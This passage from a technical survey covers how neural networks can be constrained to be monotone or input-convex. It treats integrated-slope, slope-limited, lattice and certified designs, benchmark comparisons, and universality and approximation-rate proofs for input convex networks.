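All these results require saturation. Leaky ReLU equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $\alpha z$ for negative $z$, with a small slope $\alpha$ such as 0.01, so it never levels off. Sartor and colleagues left open whether monotone networks can use such activations, and the answer depends on whether the depth may grow.

Leaky ReLU networks with non-negative weights and a fixed depth are not universal, even if they can alternate freely between Leaky ReLU and its reflection. In such a network with one input and $L$ hidden layers, the slope is a sum over paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its $L$ activations. Every activation has slope $\alpha$ or 1, so moving to another input changes a path's contribution by a factor of at most $1/\alpha^L$. The network's slope therefore varies by at most this factor, however wide the network is.

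The slope of a monotone target can vary more. Let $f$ rise from 0 to 1 over an interval of length $\alpha^L$ and then stay level for a length of 1. A network with error $e$ rises by at least $1-2e$ over the short interval, so its average slope there is at least $(1-2e)/\alpha^L$. It must then rise by at least $1-2e$ over the level stretch, where an error of $e$ allows a rise of at most $2e$, so $e\ge\tfrac14$.

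Leaky ReLU is enough if the depth can grow. Applying it $k$ times in a row leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by $\alpha^k$, which comes as close to ReLU as desired on a bounded region for large enough $k$. Replacing each layer of the alternating ReLU network with $k$ Leaky ReLU layers, or $k$ reflected ones, therefore gives a universal family for monotone functions. The switch layer can also build this network, since the signs of its weights determine which activation it uses.

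For $\alpha=0.01$ and three hidden layers, slopes can differ by a factor of a million. The fixed-depth limit therefore matters only for targets with extremely steep rises next to nearly flat stretches.

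## Monotone networks built without sign constraints

A network can be monotone even if some of its weights are negative, as in the ramp example. Several designs allow weights of either sign and obtain monotonicity by controlling the slope of the output or the entries of a look-up table. Other methods train an ordinary network, then check it for violations of monotonicity or correct its predictions.

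### Integrating a positive function

A function of one input is monotone if its slope is never negative. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore use a network $f$ for the slope and integrate it:

$$F(x)=\beta+\int_0^x f(t)\,dt.$$

The weights of $f$ may have any sign. The only restriction is that its output must be positive, which a final step ensures by replacing $z$ with $z+1$ if $z\ge0$ and with $e^z$ otherwise.

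Universality follows from the classical theorems. If a monotone target $T$ on [0, 1] has a continuous slope, an unrestricted network can approximate that slope to within $\varepsilon$ while staying positive. With $\beta=T(0)$, the errors in the slope accumulate over a length of at most 1, so $F$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $T$. Other monotone targets need smoothing first. For example, $\sqrt x$ has an infinite slope at 0, but $\sqrt{x+0.0001}$ is within 0.01 of it and has a slope of 50 at 0.

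The main drawback is that every prediction requires a computer to estimate the integral by evaluating $f$ at several points. Wehenkel and Louppe note that the faster $f$ can change, the more points are required. In the square-root example, the slope drops from 50 to about 5 between $x=0$ and $x=0.01$, so the estimate needs many points.

Using too few points can break monotonicity, because only the exact integral is guaranteed to be monotone. With two points, the trapezoidal rule estimates the integral as $x\,(f(0)+f(x))/2$. If $f$ equals 1 up to $x=1$ and then drops to 0.1 at $x=1.1$, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.605, although the exact integral rises.

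The formula also guarantees monotonicity in only one input. Other inputs $u$ can enter both $f$ and $\beta$ without restriction, so $F(x,u)$ is monotone in $x$ and arbitrary in $u$. Adding one such integral for each of two inputs gives a function $F_1(x_1)+F_2(x_2)$ that is monotone in both, but its values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as those at (1, 0) and (0, 1). It therefore differs from $\min(x_1,x_2)$ by at least ¼ at one of these points. If $F_1$ also depends on $x_2$, raising $x_2$ may lower $F_1$, so the sum is no longer guaranteed to be monotone in $x_2$.

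### Adding a steep linear term

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, handle any number of monotone inputs. They start with a network $g$ whose slope in each input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and add a linear term:

$$N(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_i x_i.$$

Every slope of $N$ then lies between 0 and $2\lambda$, so $N$ is monotone. Conversely, if a monotone target has slopes of at most $2\lambda$, subtracting the linear term leaves a function with slopes between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The design can therefore approximate all such targets if $g$ can approximate every function with slopes in that range.

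The limit must apply to each slope separately, not to the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of the squared slopes). With two inputs, $N$ can be flat in both only if both slopes of $g$ are $-\lambda$, which gives a gradient of length about $1.41\lambda$. If the length is limited to $\lambda$, the two slopes of $N$ always add up to at least about $0.59\lambda$, so $N$ rises by at least that much from (0, 0) to (1, 1), even if the target is level there.

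Restricting the sizes of the weights can enforce the correct limit. Every weight in the first layer must lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. At each later unit, including the output, the absolute values of the incoming weights must add up to at most 1. Such a weighted sum cannot be steeper than its steepest input, and ReLU never increases a slope.

### Why ReLU fails and sorting works

ReLU networks with these weight limits are not universal among slope-limited functions. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, recall that for $\lambda=1$ these networks cannot approximate $|x|$ on [−1, 1], although its slope is always −1 or 1 where it is defined.

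To find the smallest possible error, let $p$ and $q$ be the changes in a unit's value when $x$ moves from 0 to −1 and from 0 to 1. A first-layer weighted sum with weight $w$ has $p=-w$ and $q=w$, so $p$, $q$ and $p+q$ all lie between −1 and 1. Later weighted sums keep all three within these bounds because their absolute weights add up to at most 1. ReLU also keeps them within these bounds. It replaces $p$ with a number between 0 and $p$, and $q$ with a number between 0 and $q$. This cannot increase $|p+q|$ if $p$ and $q$ have the same sign, and if they have opposite signs, $|p+q|$ is at most the larger of $|p|$ and $|q|$. So $p+q$ is at most 1 for the whole network, whereas for $|x|$ it is 2. If the network's error is at most $e$, these two values of $p+q$ differ by at most $4e$, so $e\ge\tfrac14$.

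With one input, a larger $\lambda$ can help. Representing the monotone function $x+|x|$ requires $g(x)=|x|$ when $\lambda=1$. But when $\lambda=2$, the function equals $2x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so $g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which a ReLU network can compute within the limits.

With two monotone inputs, no value of $\lambda$ is enough. Take the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ on $[-1,1]^2$, and let $p$ and $q$ now be the changes from (0, 1) to (−1, −1) and to (1, −1). For a first-layer weighted sum, $p$ and $q$ are at most $3\lambda$ in size and $p+q$ is at most $4\lambda$. These bounds pass through the layers as before. The linear term contributes exactly $-4\lambda$, so the complete network satisfies

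$$N(-1,-1)+N(1,-1)\le 2N(0,1).$$

For the target, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the error is again at least ¼. The argument applies to every non-decreasing activation that has a slope of at most 1 and acts on one value at a time. In a related result for limits on the gradient's length, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that such a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

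ReLU fails because an inactive unit passes on no slope at all, which wastes part of the limited total. Anil and colleagues avoid this by using *GroupSort*, an activation that sorts the values in each small group of units. With groups of two, it turns $(u,v)$ into $(\max(u,v),\min(u,v))$. The slopes change places but never shrink. Sorting $x$ and $-x$ and keeping the larger gives $|x|$ exactly. The two-input target is equally easy, because

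$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)=\max\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2},\frac{-x_1-x_2}{2}\right)+\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}.$$

The maximum comes from sorting two first-layer sums, and the last term is the linear term with $\lambda=\tfrac12$.

Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with these weight limits can approximate every function $g$ with slopes between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Their proof uses the fact that the maximum or minimum of two such networks is another such network. A direct construction on a cube takes a fine grid of points $y$ and computes

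$$\max_y\Bigl(g(y)-\lambda\sum_i|x_i-y_i|\Bigr).$$

Because of the slope limit, no term exceeds $g(x)$, and the term for a grid point near $x$ is close to $g(x)$. Each $-|x_i-y_i|$ is the smaller of $x_i-y_i$ and $y_i-x_i$, so the whole expression is a maximum of minima of affine functions with weights $\pm\lambda$, and repeated sorting computes it.

This construction needs very many units, but smooth targets need fewer. González-Sanz and colleagues proved that sorting networks with a fixed slope limit reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-q/\alpha}$ weights and biases, where $q$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha>1$ measures the target's smoothness. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the best possible rate for networks of comparable complexity. But their slope limit may exceed the target's steepest slope, so the theorem does not directly give a rate for monotone networks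 with a prescribed $\lambda$.

The user has to choose $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the network rises by at most 1/8 between 0 and 1/16, where $\sqrt x$ rises by 1/4, so its error is at least 1/16. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this error, but $g$ must then have the steeper slope $-\lambda$ wherever the network is flat. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) points out that monotone networks of this kind therefore often work at their slope limit, where the weakness of ReLU matters in practice.

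Nolte and colleagues also tried other ways of limiting the weights. Networks trained better with one that normalises each column of a weight matrix separately. They had no proof that networks with this limit are universal, but they found no function that a deep enough network could not fit. They name initialisation as another weakness, since common methods are not designed for normalised weights.

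### Look-up tables with ordered entries

A *lattice* is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. With two inputs between 0 and 1, it stores a value $\theta$ for each corner of the square and computes

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\theta_{00}+x_1(1-x_2)\theta_{10}+(1-x_1)x_2\theta_{01}+x_1x_2\theta_{11}.$$

Its slope in $x_1$ is a weighted average of $\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11}-\theta_{01}$. The lattice is therefore monotone in $x_1$ exactly when neither difference is negative. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves the corresponding rule for $D$ inputs, which compares the values at the two ends of each edge of the cube. The cube has $D\,2^{D-1}$ edges, so the rule requires 5,120 comparisons for ten inputs and about ten million for twenty.

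*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that a lattice with enough grid points along each axis can approximate any continuous function. If the target is monotone, its values at the grid points are already in order, so they can be used as the lattice's entries. A fine enough grid then makes the error as small as desired, by the earlier argument about the corners of grid cells. But a lattice with eleven points along each of ten axes has about $2.6\times10^{10}$ entries.

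*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) keeps the tables small by combining many lattices with a few inputs each. Layers of lattices alternate with linear layers that have non-negative weights and with *calibrators*, piecewise linear functions of one input with ordered values. Training determines which combinations of the original inputs feed into each lattice. The linear layers still have sign constraints, but the lattices and calibrators can bend upwards or downwards.

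Lattices that use the interpolation above need the other layers. "Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" shows that if the lattices in one layer share no inputs and their outputs feed into another lattice, a single larger lattice can compute the same function.

Their universality proof uses a different interpolation, which splits the square along its diagonal and is linear on each half. This lattice computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ when $\theta_{00}=0$ and the other corners are 1, and $\min(x_1,x_2)$ when $\theta_{11}=1$ and the other corners are 0. A linear layer followed by two layers of such lattices can therefore reproduce a min-max network, which is universal for monotone functions.

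Seungil You and colleagues used the smoother interpolation in all their experiments, so this proof does not cover the networks they trained. An argument based on calibrators can cover them. A calibrator can be a steep ramp, which is almost a threshold, so three pairs of linear and calibrator layers followed by a linear output can approximate the threshold networks with three hidden layers described earlier.

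Training has to keep the entries in order. After every gradient step, You and colleagues replace negative weights with 0 and move the calibrator and lattice values to the nearest ordered set. A lattice with $S$ inputs has to satisfy on the order of $S\,2^S$ inequalities each time.

### Penalising negative slopes and checking the result

Training can push an ordinary network toward monotonicity by discouraging negative slopes. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) adds a penalty for them to the training objective. A penalty alone doesn't guarantee monotonicity, because it acts only at the points where training evaluates it.

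Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, combine a penalty with a proof. They train a ReLU network to minimise its usual loss plus

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_i\max\bigl(0,-\partial f/\partial x_i\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the average runs over random points in the input region. They then compute the network's smallest slope over the whole region. If it is negative, they multiply $\lambda$ by ten and train again, until the network passes. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not a slope limit.

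For one hidden layer, the slope in input $i$ is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's weight on input $i$ times its output weight. Checking monotonicity means finding the lowest such sum among the combinations of active units that can occur. In $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, for example, the second unit alone would give a slope of −1, but it is active only when the first is too. The slope is therefore always 0, 1 or 2, and the network is monotone.

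Liu and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with standard software. On a computer with 48 cores, the check took less than four seconds for 100 hidden units. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 units, but a non-negative lower bound on the slope is enough to show that the network is monotone.

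For deeper networks, they divide the network into blocks with one hidden layer each and check that every block is monotone. This test can reject a monotone network whose blocks are not all monotone, so they apply the penalty to each block during training. The networks that pass are still universal for monotone functions. They include the alternating networks of ReLU and reflected ReLU, because a layer of either kind with non-negative weights is a monotone block.

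The method produces monotone networks that cannot be recognised as monotone from the signs of their weights. In one trained network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. Liu and colleagues also found that checking one feature at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. For one person in a data set about reoffending, the predicted risk rose with each of four features separately, but lowering several features at once also raised the risk.

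Monotonicity is harder to check in networks with smooth activations. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that testing a trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness to small input changes. For sigmoid networks, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Monotonicity checkers therefore usually either handle only piecewise linear networks or sometimes return no answer.

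### Correcting predictions with counterexamples

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, make the predictions monotone even if the trained network $f$ is not. Their tool, COMET, replaces $f(x)$ with the largest output at any input that is no higher:

$$f^u(x)=\max\{f(x'):x'\le x\}.$$

If a network predicts a lower price for a house with four rooms than for one with three, $f^u$ raises the four-room prediction to at least the three-room one. Apart from a constant, $f^u$ is the best monotone approximation described earlier, applied to the network instead of the target, so it is monotone for the same reason.

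This correction never increases the maximum error for a monotone target $T$. If $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $T$ everywhere, then $f^u(x)\ge f(x)\ge T(x)-\varepsilon$. The maximum occurs at some $x'\le x$, so $f^u(x)=f(x')\le T(x')+\varepsilon\le T(x)+\varepsilon$. Since unrestricted ReLU networks are universal for all continuous functions, corrected ones are universal for monotone functions.

Finding the maximum requires running an automated solver for every prediction. On a data set of cars, this added a few seconds, and larger networks took longer. Searching for the worst violation anywhere in the input region took 48 minutes for a single input.

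COMET can also use the violations for training. It finds the worst violations relative to each training point, labels the points involved with the average of their predictions (for regression tasks) and retrains the network. This reduced the number of violations on test data by 62% on average, so the correction was usually still necessary. Retraining and correction together lowered the mean squared error for the cars from 9.33 for the unrestricted network to 8.81. The monotonicity constraint appears to have helped the network generalise, although the scores varied by more than this between different splits of the data.

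### Monotone in some inputs only

Most applications require monotonicity in only a few inputs. A function is monotone in a chosen set of inputs if it never falls when some of them rise and all the others stay fixed. The slope-limited design achieves this by including only the chosen inputs in the linear term:

$$N(\text{area},\text{year})=g(\text{area},\text{year})+\lambda\cdot\text{area}.$$

The price then never falls as the area grows, but its slope in the year can be anything from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$. A lattice applies its order rules only along the axes of the chosen inputs, penalties cover only the slopes in those inputs, and COMET varies only those inputs in its search.

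In layered designs, the constraint has to apply in every layer that the chosen inputs affect. If any input to a lattice is one of the chosen ones, You and colleagues require the next layer to be monotone in that lattice's output. The remaining signals pass through a separate weight matrix without sign constraints, as they also do in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025). Liu and colleagues constrain half the units of certain layers and cut all connections from the chosen inputs to the other half.

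Sign-constrained networks need only the change described earlier, which lets the first-layer weights on unrestricted inputs take either sign. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) also covers inputs in which the output must be non-increasing, by requiring their first-layer weights to be non-positive.

Partial monotonicity constrains how the outputs for two inputs compare only when the inputs agree on every unrestricted feature. In a data set with 276 features, of which 8 are monotone, hardly any two real examples will agree on the other 268. The guarantee therefore applies mostly to hypothetical changes to a single example, such as raising a loan applicant's income.

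### How the designs compare on data

Sartor and colleagues compared their switch layer with other monotone models on five data sets: COMPAS (reoffending), Blog Feedback (the number of comments on blog posts), Loan Defaulter (unpaid loans), Auto MPG (the fuel economy of cars) and Heart Disease (diagnoses). The other models include the designs above, XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, and the scalable monotonic networks of Kim and Lee (2024). The numbers after ± give the spread of the scores.

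| Model | COMPAS, accuracy (%) | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error | Loan Defaulter, accuracy (%) | Auto MPG, mean squared error | Heart Disease, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Monotone features* | *4 of 13* | *8 of 276* | *5 of 28* | *3 of 7* | *2 of 13* |
| XGBoost | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4 |
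| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3 | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2 |
| Penalty and verification | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1 |
| Non-negative weights, three activations | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0 |
| Scalable monotonic network | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4 |
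| Slope-limited network | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2 |
| Switch layer | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1 |

The switch layer has or shares the best score on every data set, but most of the gaps are small. On COMPAS, its lead over plain non-negative sigmoid networks is 0.2 percentage points. The test set that Liu and colleagues used has 1,235 people, so this is a difference of two or three people. Sampling that many people gives the measured accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points, much more than the spreads in the table. Many rows also repeat scores from earlier papers, where the models were tuned separately.

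Plain sigmoid networks do well on three of the five data sets despite their small gradients. On Loan Defaulter they are again 0.2 points behind the best models, and on Blog Feedback their error is about 3% higher than the lowest. They do clearly worse on Auto MPG, with a typical error of about 3.2 miles per gallon against 2.7 for the switch layer, and on Heart Disease, where they trail by five points. However, Auto MPG has only 398 cars, and the scores of most models vary widely.

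Non-negative networks did worse in earlier papers. Liu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 67.3% on COMPAS and an error of 0.168 on Blog Feedback for non-negative networks with the same structure as their own ReLU networks. In a test by You and colleagues with ten features, all monotone, non-negative ReLU networks had a mean squared error of 1.39, against 1.21 for deep lattice networks. The restriction to convex functions probably explains much of the gap between these results and those for sigmoid networks.

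Accuracy on COMPAS is weak evidence of which designs can approximate complicated functions, because a very small network can match a large one. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% with a slope-limited network of only 37 weights and biases, while the verified network of Liu and colleagues scored 68.8% with 23,112. On Loan Defaulter, a slope-limited network with 69 parameters reached 65.3% using only some of the features.

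*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (June 2026) also found no clear winner. It tested monotone networks that learn a one-variable function for each connection instead of a single weight. These networks scored 69.6% on COMPAS, against 69.5% for smooth min-max networks, and 65.49% on Loan Defaulter, against 65.47%. On Heart Disease, smooth min-max networks led by 91.3% to 89.6%. On Auto MPG, the new networks had a mean squared error of 6.7, against 6.2 for a rival design of the same type, but the difference is not statistically significant given the spread of ±4.2.

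## Input convex networks and why they reach every convex function

ReLU networks with non-negative weights compute only functions that are both monotone and convex, and they cannot approximate all of those. If the weights that act directly on the input may take either sign, the output is still convex but no longer has to be monotone. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) used this principle to design the *input convex neural network* (ICNN) in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. ICNNs can approximate every continuous convex function on a bounded region, including $\max(x_1,x_2)$, for which non-negative ReLU networks have a maximum error of at least ¼ on the unit square.

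### The architecture and its sign rules

Each hidden layer of an ICNN receives the previous layer's output and also the original input:

$$z_{k+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_kz_k+U_kx+b_k)\quad\text{for }k=0,\dots,L-1,\qquad N(x)=c\cdot z_L+a\cdot x+\beta,$$

with $z_0=0$. The entries of $W_k$ and $c$ must be non-negative. The weights $U_k$ and $a$ belong to *direct connections* from the input and may have either sign, as may the biases.

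The network $N$ is convex by the same layer-by-layer argument as for non-negative ReLU networks, starting from $z_0=0$. The only new terms are the direct connections. Adding the affine function $U_kx+b_k$ to the convex function $W_kz_k$ gives a convex function, whatever the signs of the weights in $U_k$, because an affine function satisfies the convexity inequality with equality. The same is true of adding $a\cdot x+\beta$ in the output layer.

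A single negative weight on a hidden unit's output can make the network non-convex. For example, an output weight of −1 turns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ into the concave function $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Negative weights between hidden layers can also break convexity. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$, a second-layer unit with weights of −1 on both terms and a bias of 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-|x|)$, which has a peak at 0.

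Amos and colleagues prove that an input convex network is convex in its input if its activations are convex and non-decreasing. The sigmoid fails this condition because it is not convex. Squaring is convex but decreases on negative inputs. Applying it to the convex function $x^2-1$ gives $(x^2-1)^2$, which has a peak between its two minima, so it is not convex. In the first hidden layer, a convex activation is enough because it acts on an affine function of the input.

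Amos and colleagues stress the word "input" in the name. The network is convex in its input $x$ once its weights are fixed, but finding good weights is still a non-convex problem.

An ordinary ReLU network needs no direct connections, because later layers can recover the input as $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The sign rule forbids that subtraction, so without a direct connection to the output, $N$ could never fall below $\beta$ and could not compute even the function $x$ on the whole line.

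There is a way round this on a bounded region. If every input lies between $-B$ and $B$, the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+B)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(B-x_i)$ are always active, so they equal $x_i+B$ and $B-x_i$. Later layers can build any affine function from these units with non-negative weights and a suitable bias. Direct connections therefore save two units per input in each hidden layer but do not enlarge the set of functions that ICNNs can approximate on a bounded region.

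### Universality by tangent planes

The universality proof first approximates a convex function by a *max-affine* function, the maximum of finitely many affine functions, and then builds an ICNN that computes this maximum exactly.

A tangent plane to a convex function $f$ never rises above $f$. For a finite set of points $y$ in the region, the function

$$h(x)=\max_y\bigl(f(y)+\nabla f(y)\cdot(x-y)\bigr)$$

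therefore stays at or below $f$ and touches it at each $y$. Choose the points so that every $x$ in the region is within a distance $r$ of one of them. If the gradient of $f$ has length at most $S$, then $f$ and the tangent plane each change by at most $Sr$ between that point and $x$. The gap between $f$ and $h$ is then at most $2Sr$, which is as small as we like for small enough $r$.

At a kink, any plane that touches the graph and stays below it can replace the tangent plane. Some convex functions are infinitely steep at the edge of the region, as $-\sqrt x$ is at 0. In that case we first replace $f(x)$ by $f(p+(1-\delta)(x-p))$, where $p$ is a point inside the region and $\delta$ is small. This slightly stretched copy of $f$ is still convex and close to the original, and its slopes are bounded.

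The second step uses the earlier identity $\max(u,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)+v$. If $u$ comes from the hidden layers and $v$ is an affine function of the input, the minus sign is harmless, because a direct connection can supply $-v$. For affine functions $u_1,\dots,u_m$, let

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-u_2),\qquad z_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{k-1}+u_k-u_{k+1}),\qquad N=z_{m-1}+u_m.$$

By the identity, $z_1+u_2$ is the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$. So $z_2$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(\max(u_1,u_2)-u_3)$, and $z_2+u_3$ is the maximum of the first three functions. Continuing in this way gives the maximum of all $m$ functions, and every weight between hidden layers is 1.

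Chen, Shi and Zhang proved in 2019 that ICNNs are universal for convex functions, using a network with one unit in each hidden layer. For a network of this shape with $d$ inputs, Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, count $m-1$ hidden layers and $(d+1)m$ weights and biases.

Take $x^2$ on [−1, 1] with tangents at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The tangent at $t$ is $2tx-t^2$, and it lies $(x-t)^2$ below the target. The four tangents are

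$$-1.5x-0.5625,\quad -0.5x-0.0625,\quad 0.5x-0.0625,\quad 1.5x-0.5625.$$

No point of the interval is more than 0.25 from the nearest point of contact, so the uniform error is $0.25^2=1/16$, reached at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The ICNN has three hidden units, one per layer:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.5),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-x),\quad z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2-x+0.5),\quad N=z_3+1.5x-0.5625.$$

At $x=-0.8$ the units output 0.3, 1.1 and 2.4, so $N=0.6375$, while the target is 0.64. Since the network is never above the target, raising the output bias by 1/32 halves the maximum error.

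### Why one hidden layer is not enough for two inputs

With one input, a single hidden layer of three units computes exactly the same function:

$$-1.5x-0.5625+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

With two inputs, a first-layer unit has a kink along an entire straight line, and non-negative output weights prevent kinks from cancelling each other. But the kinks of $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ lie on three half-lines that end at the origin. An ICNN with one hidden layer therefore cannot compute this function, and it also cannot approximate the function arbitrarily well.

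To find a lower bound on the error, consider the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its centre is the origin, and the midpoints of its sides are (0, ½), (½, 0) and (−½, −½). Each unit in the single hidden layer applies a convex function $g$ to an affine function of the inputs. Let $a\le b\le c$ be the values of this affine function at the three corners, and let $m$ be their average, which is the affine function's value at the centre.

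Suppose that $b\le m$. The values $(a+c)/2$ and $(b+c)/2$ then lie between $m$ and $c$ and add up to $(3m+c)/2$, so convexity gives

$$g\left(\tfrac{a+c}2\right)+g\left(\tfrac{b+c}2\right)\le\tfrac32g(m)+\tfrac12g(c).$$

Convexity also gives $g(\tfrac{a+b}2)\le\tfrac12g(a)+\tfrac12g(b)$. Adding the two inequalities and doubling shows that twice the sum of $g$ over the midpoints is at most its sum over the corners plus three times its value at the centre, which is Popoviciu's inequality. The case $b>m$ follows by symmetry. Affine functions satisfy the inequality with equality, so it holds for the whole network.

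For $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, twice the sum over the midpoints is 2, but the other side is 1. A network with uniform error $e$ on $[-1,1]^2$ must therefore satisfy $2-6e\le1+6e$, so $e\ge1/12$, however many units it has. The bound holds for every convex activation. *Learning Mesh Motion Techniques with Application to Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2022) also proves that one hidden layer of ReLU units fails for the target $\max(x_1+x_2,x_1-x_2,0)$. This is the same function after a linear change of inputs.

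Two hidden layers with one unit each compute the target exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2)$. Computing the maximum of more inputs exactly requires more hidden layers.

A single hidden layer does not fail for lack of affine pieces. Ten lines can cut the plane into 56 regions, and Gammer (2026), in *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, proved that ten hidden units can give a different affine function on each. The chain of running maxima would need 55 units for 56 pieces. For $n$ units and $d$ inputs, with $n\ge d$, the number of pieces can reach

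$$\sum_{j=0}^d\binom nj.$$

An earlier estimate of $2^n$, or 1,024 for ten units, was too high.

### Functions that must be convex and monotone

Some applications need a function that is convex in all inputs and also monotone in certain ones. Gammer found that restricting the signs of the direct connections from those inputs, an obvious way to enforce monotonicity, can destroy universality. For example, $\max(-2x_1-x_2,\,-x_1-2x_2)$ is convex and decreasing in both inputs. An ICNN whose direct connections are all non-positive differs from it by at least ¼ somewhere on the unit square, because such networks satisfy the same corner inequality as non-negative ReLU networks.

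The construction by running maxima fails because it uses the differences $u_k-u_{k+1}$, and a difference of two decreasing functions may increase. If the function has to be monotone in only one input, sorting the affine functions by their slope in that input gives every difference a slope of the right sign, and ReLU is still enough.

For more than one such input, Gammer changes the activation so that each unit receives two weighted sums and outputs the larger. A unit can therefore compare a running maximum with the next affine function without subtracting one from the other. Gammer proves that these networks can approximate every function in a class of convex-like energies used in elasticity.

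### How many pieces a given accuracy needs

Park and Kim derived approximation rates for smooth convex functions, meaning those whose gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance between two inputs. A tangent plane to such a function lies at most $Mr^2/2$ below it at distance $r$ from the point of contact. In a bounded region of $d$ dimensions, $m$ points can be placed so that every input is within a distance of order $m^{-1/d}$ of one of them. The tangent planes at those points therefore approximate the function's values with an error of order $Mm^{-2/d}$.

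The slopes converge more slowly, with an error of order $Mm^{-1/d}$. In the $x^2$ example, going from four evenly spaced tangents to eight reduces the largest error in the values from 1/16 to 1/64, but only halves the largest error in the slope, from 1/2 to 1/4. Slopes matter when someone uses the network to find a minimum or solve a differential equation, so Park and Kim measure values and slopes together. The combined error is of order $m^{-1/d}$, and an ICNN reaches a combined error of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights and biases.

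No max-affine function with $m$ pieces can achieve a better rate for the whole class. The proof uses the target $\tfrac M2\|x\|^2$, whose gradient $Mx$ takes a different value at every point. A max-affine function with $m$ pieces has only $m$ gradients, and $m$ points cannot lie close to every point of a $d$-dimensional ball.

This lower bound does not apply to ICNNs in general, because an ICNN can have far more affine pieces than units. For example, an ICNN can approximate the target in the proof, $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, with few units. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, the target is a sum of ten one-variable functions. Nine ReLU units per input can divide each axis into ten pieces, which keeps every slope within 0.1 of the correct value. This network has 90 units in one hidden layer and $10^{10}$ affine pieces.

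The same rates hold for softplus and standard ELU, since both are convex and non-decreasing and approach ReLU when rescaled. For example, $\tfrac1\tau\ln(1+e^{\tau z})$ exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ by at most $\ln(2)/\tau$. The next layer can absorb the factor $1/\tau$ without changing the sign of any weight.

### Semiconvex and quasiconvex functions

Many functions become convex after a simple change. Park and Kim call a function $s$ *$\rho$-semiconvex* if $s(x)+\tfrac\rho2\|x\|^2$ is convex. For example, $x^4-x^2$ is not convex, but adding $x^2$ leaves $x^4$, so it is 2-semiconvex. To approximate such a function, one trains an ICNN $F$ and outputs

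$$F(x)-\tfrac\rho2\|x\|^2.$$

The quadratic term is fixed and adds no error, so the rates for convex functions carry over.

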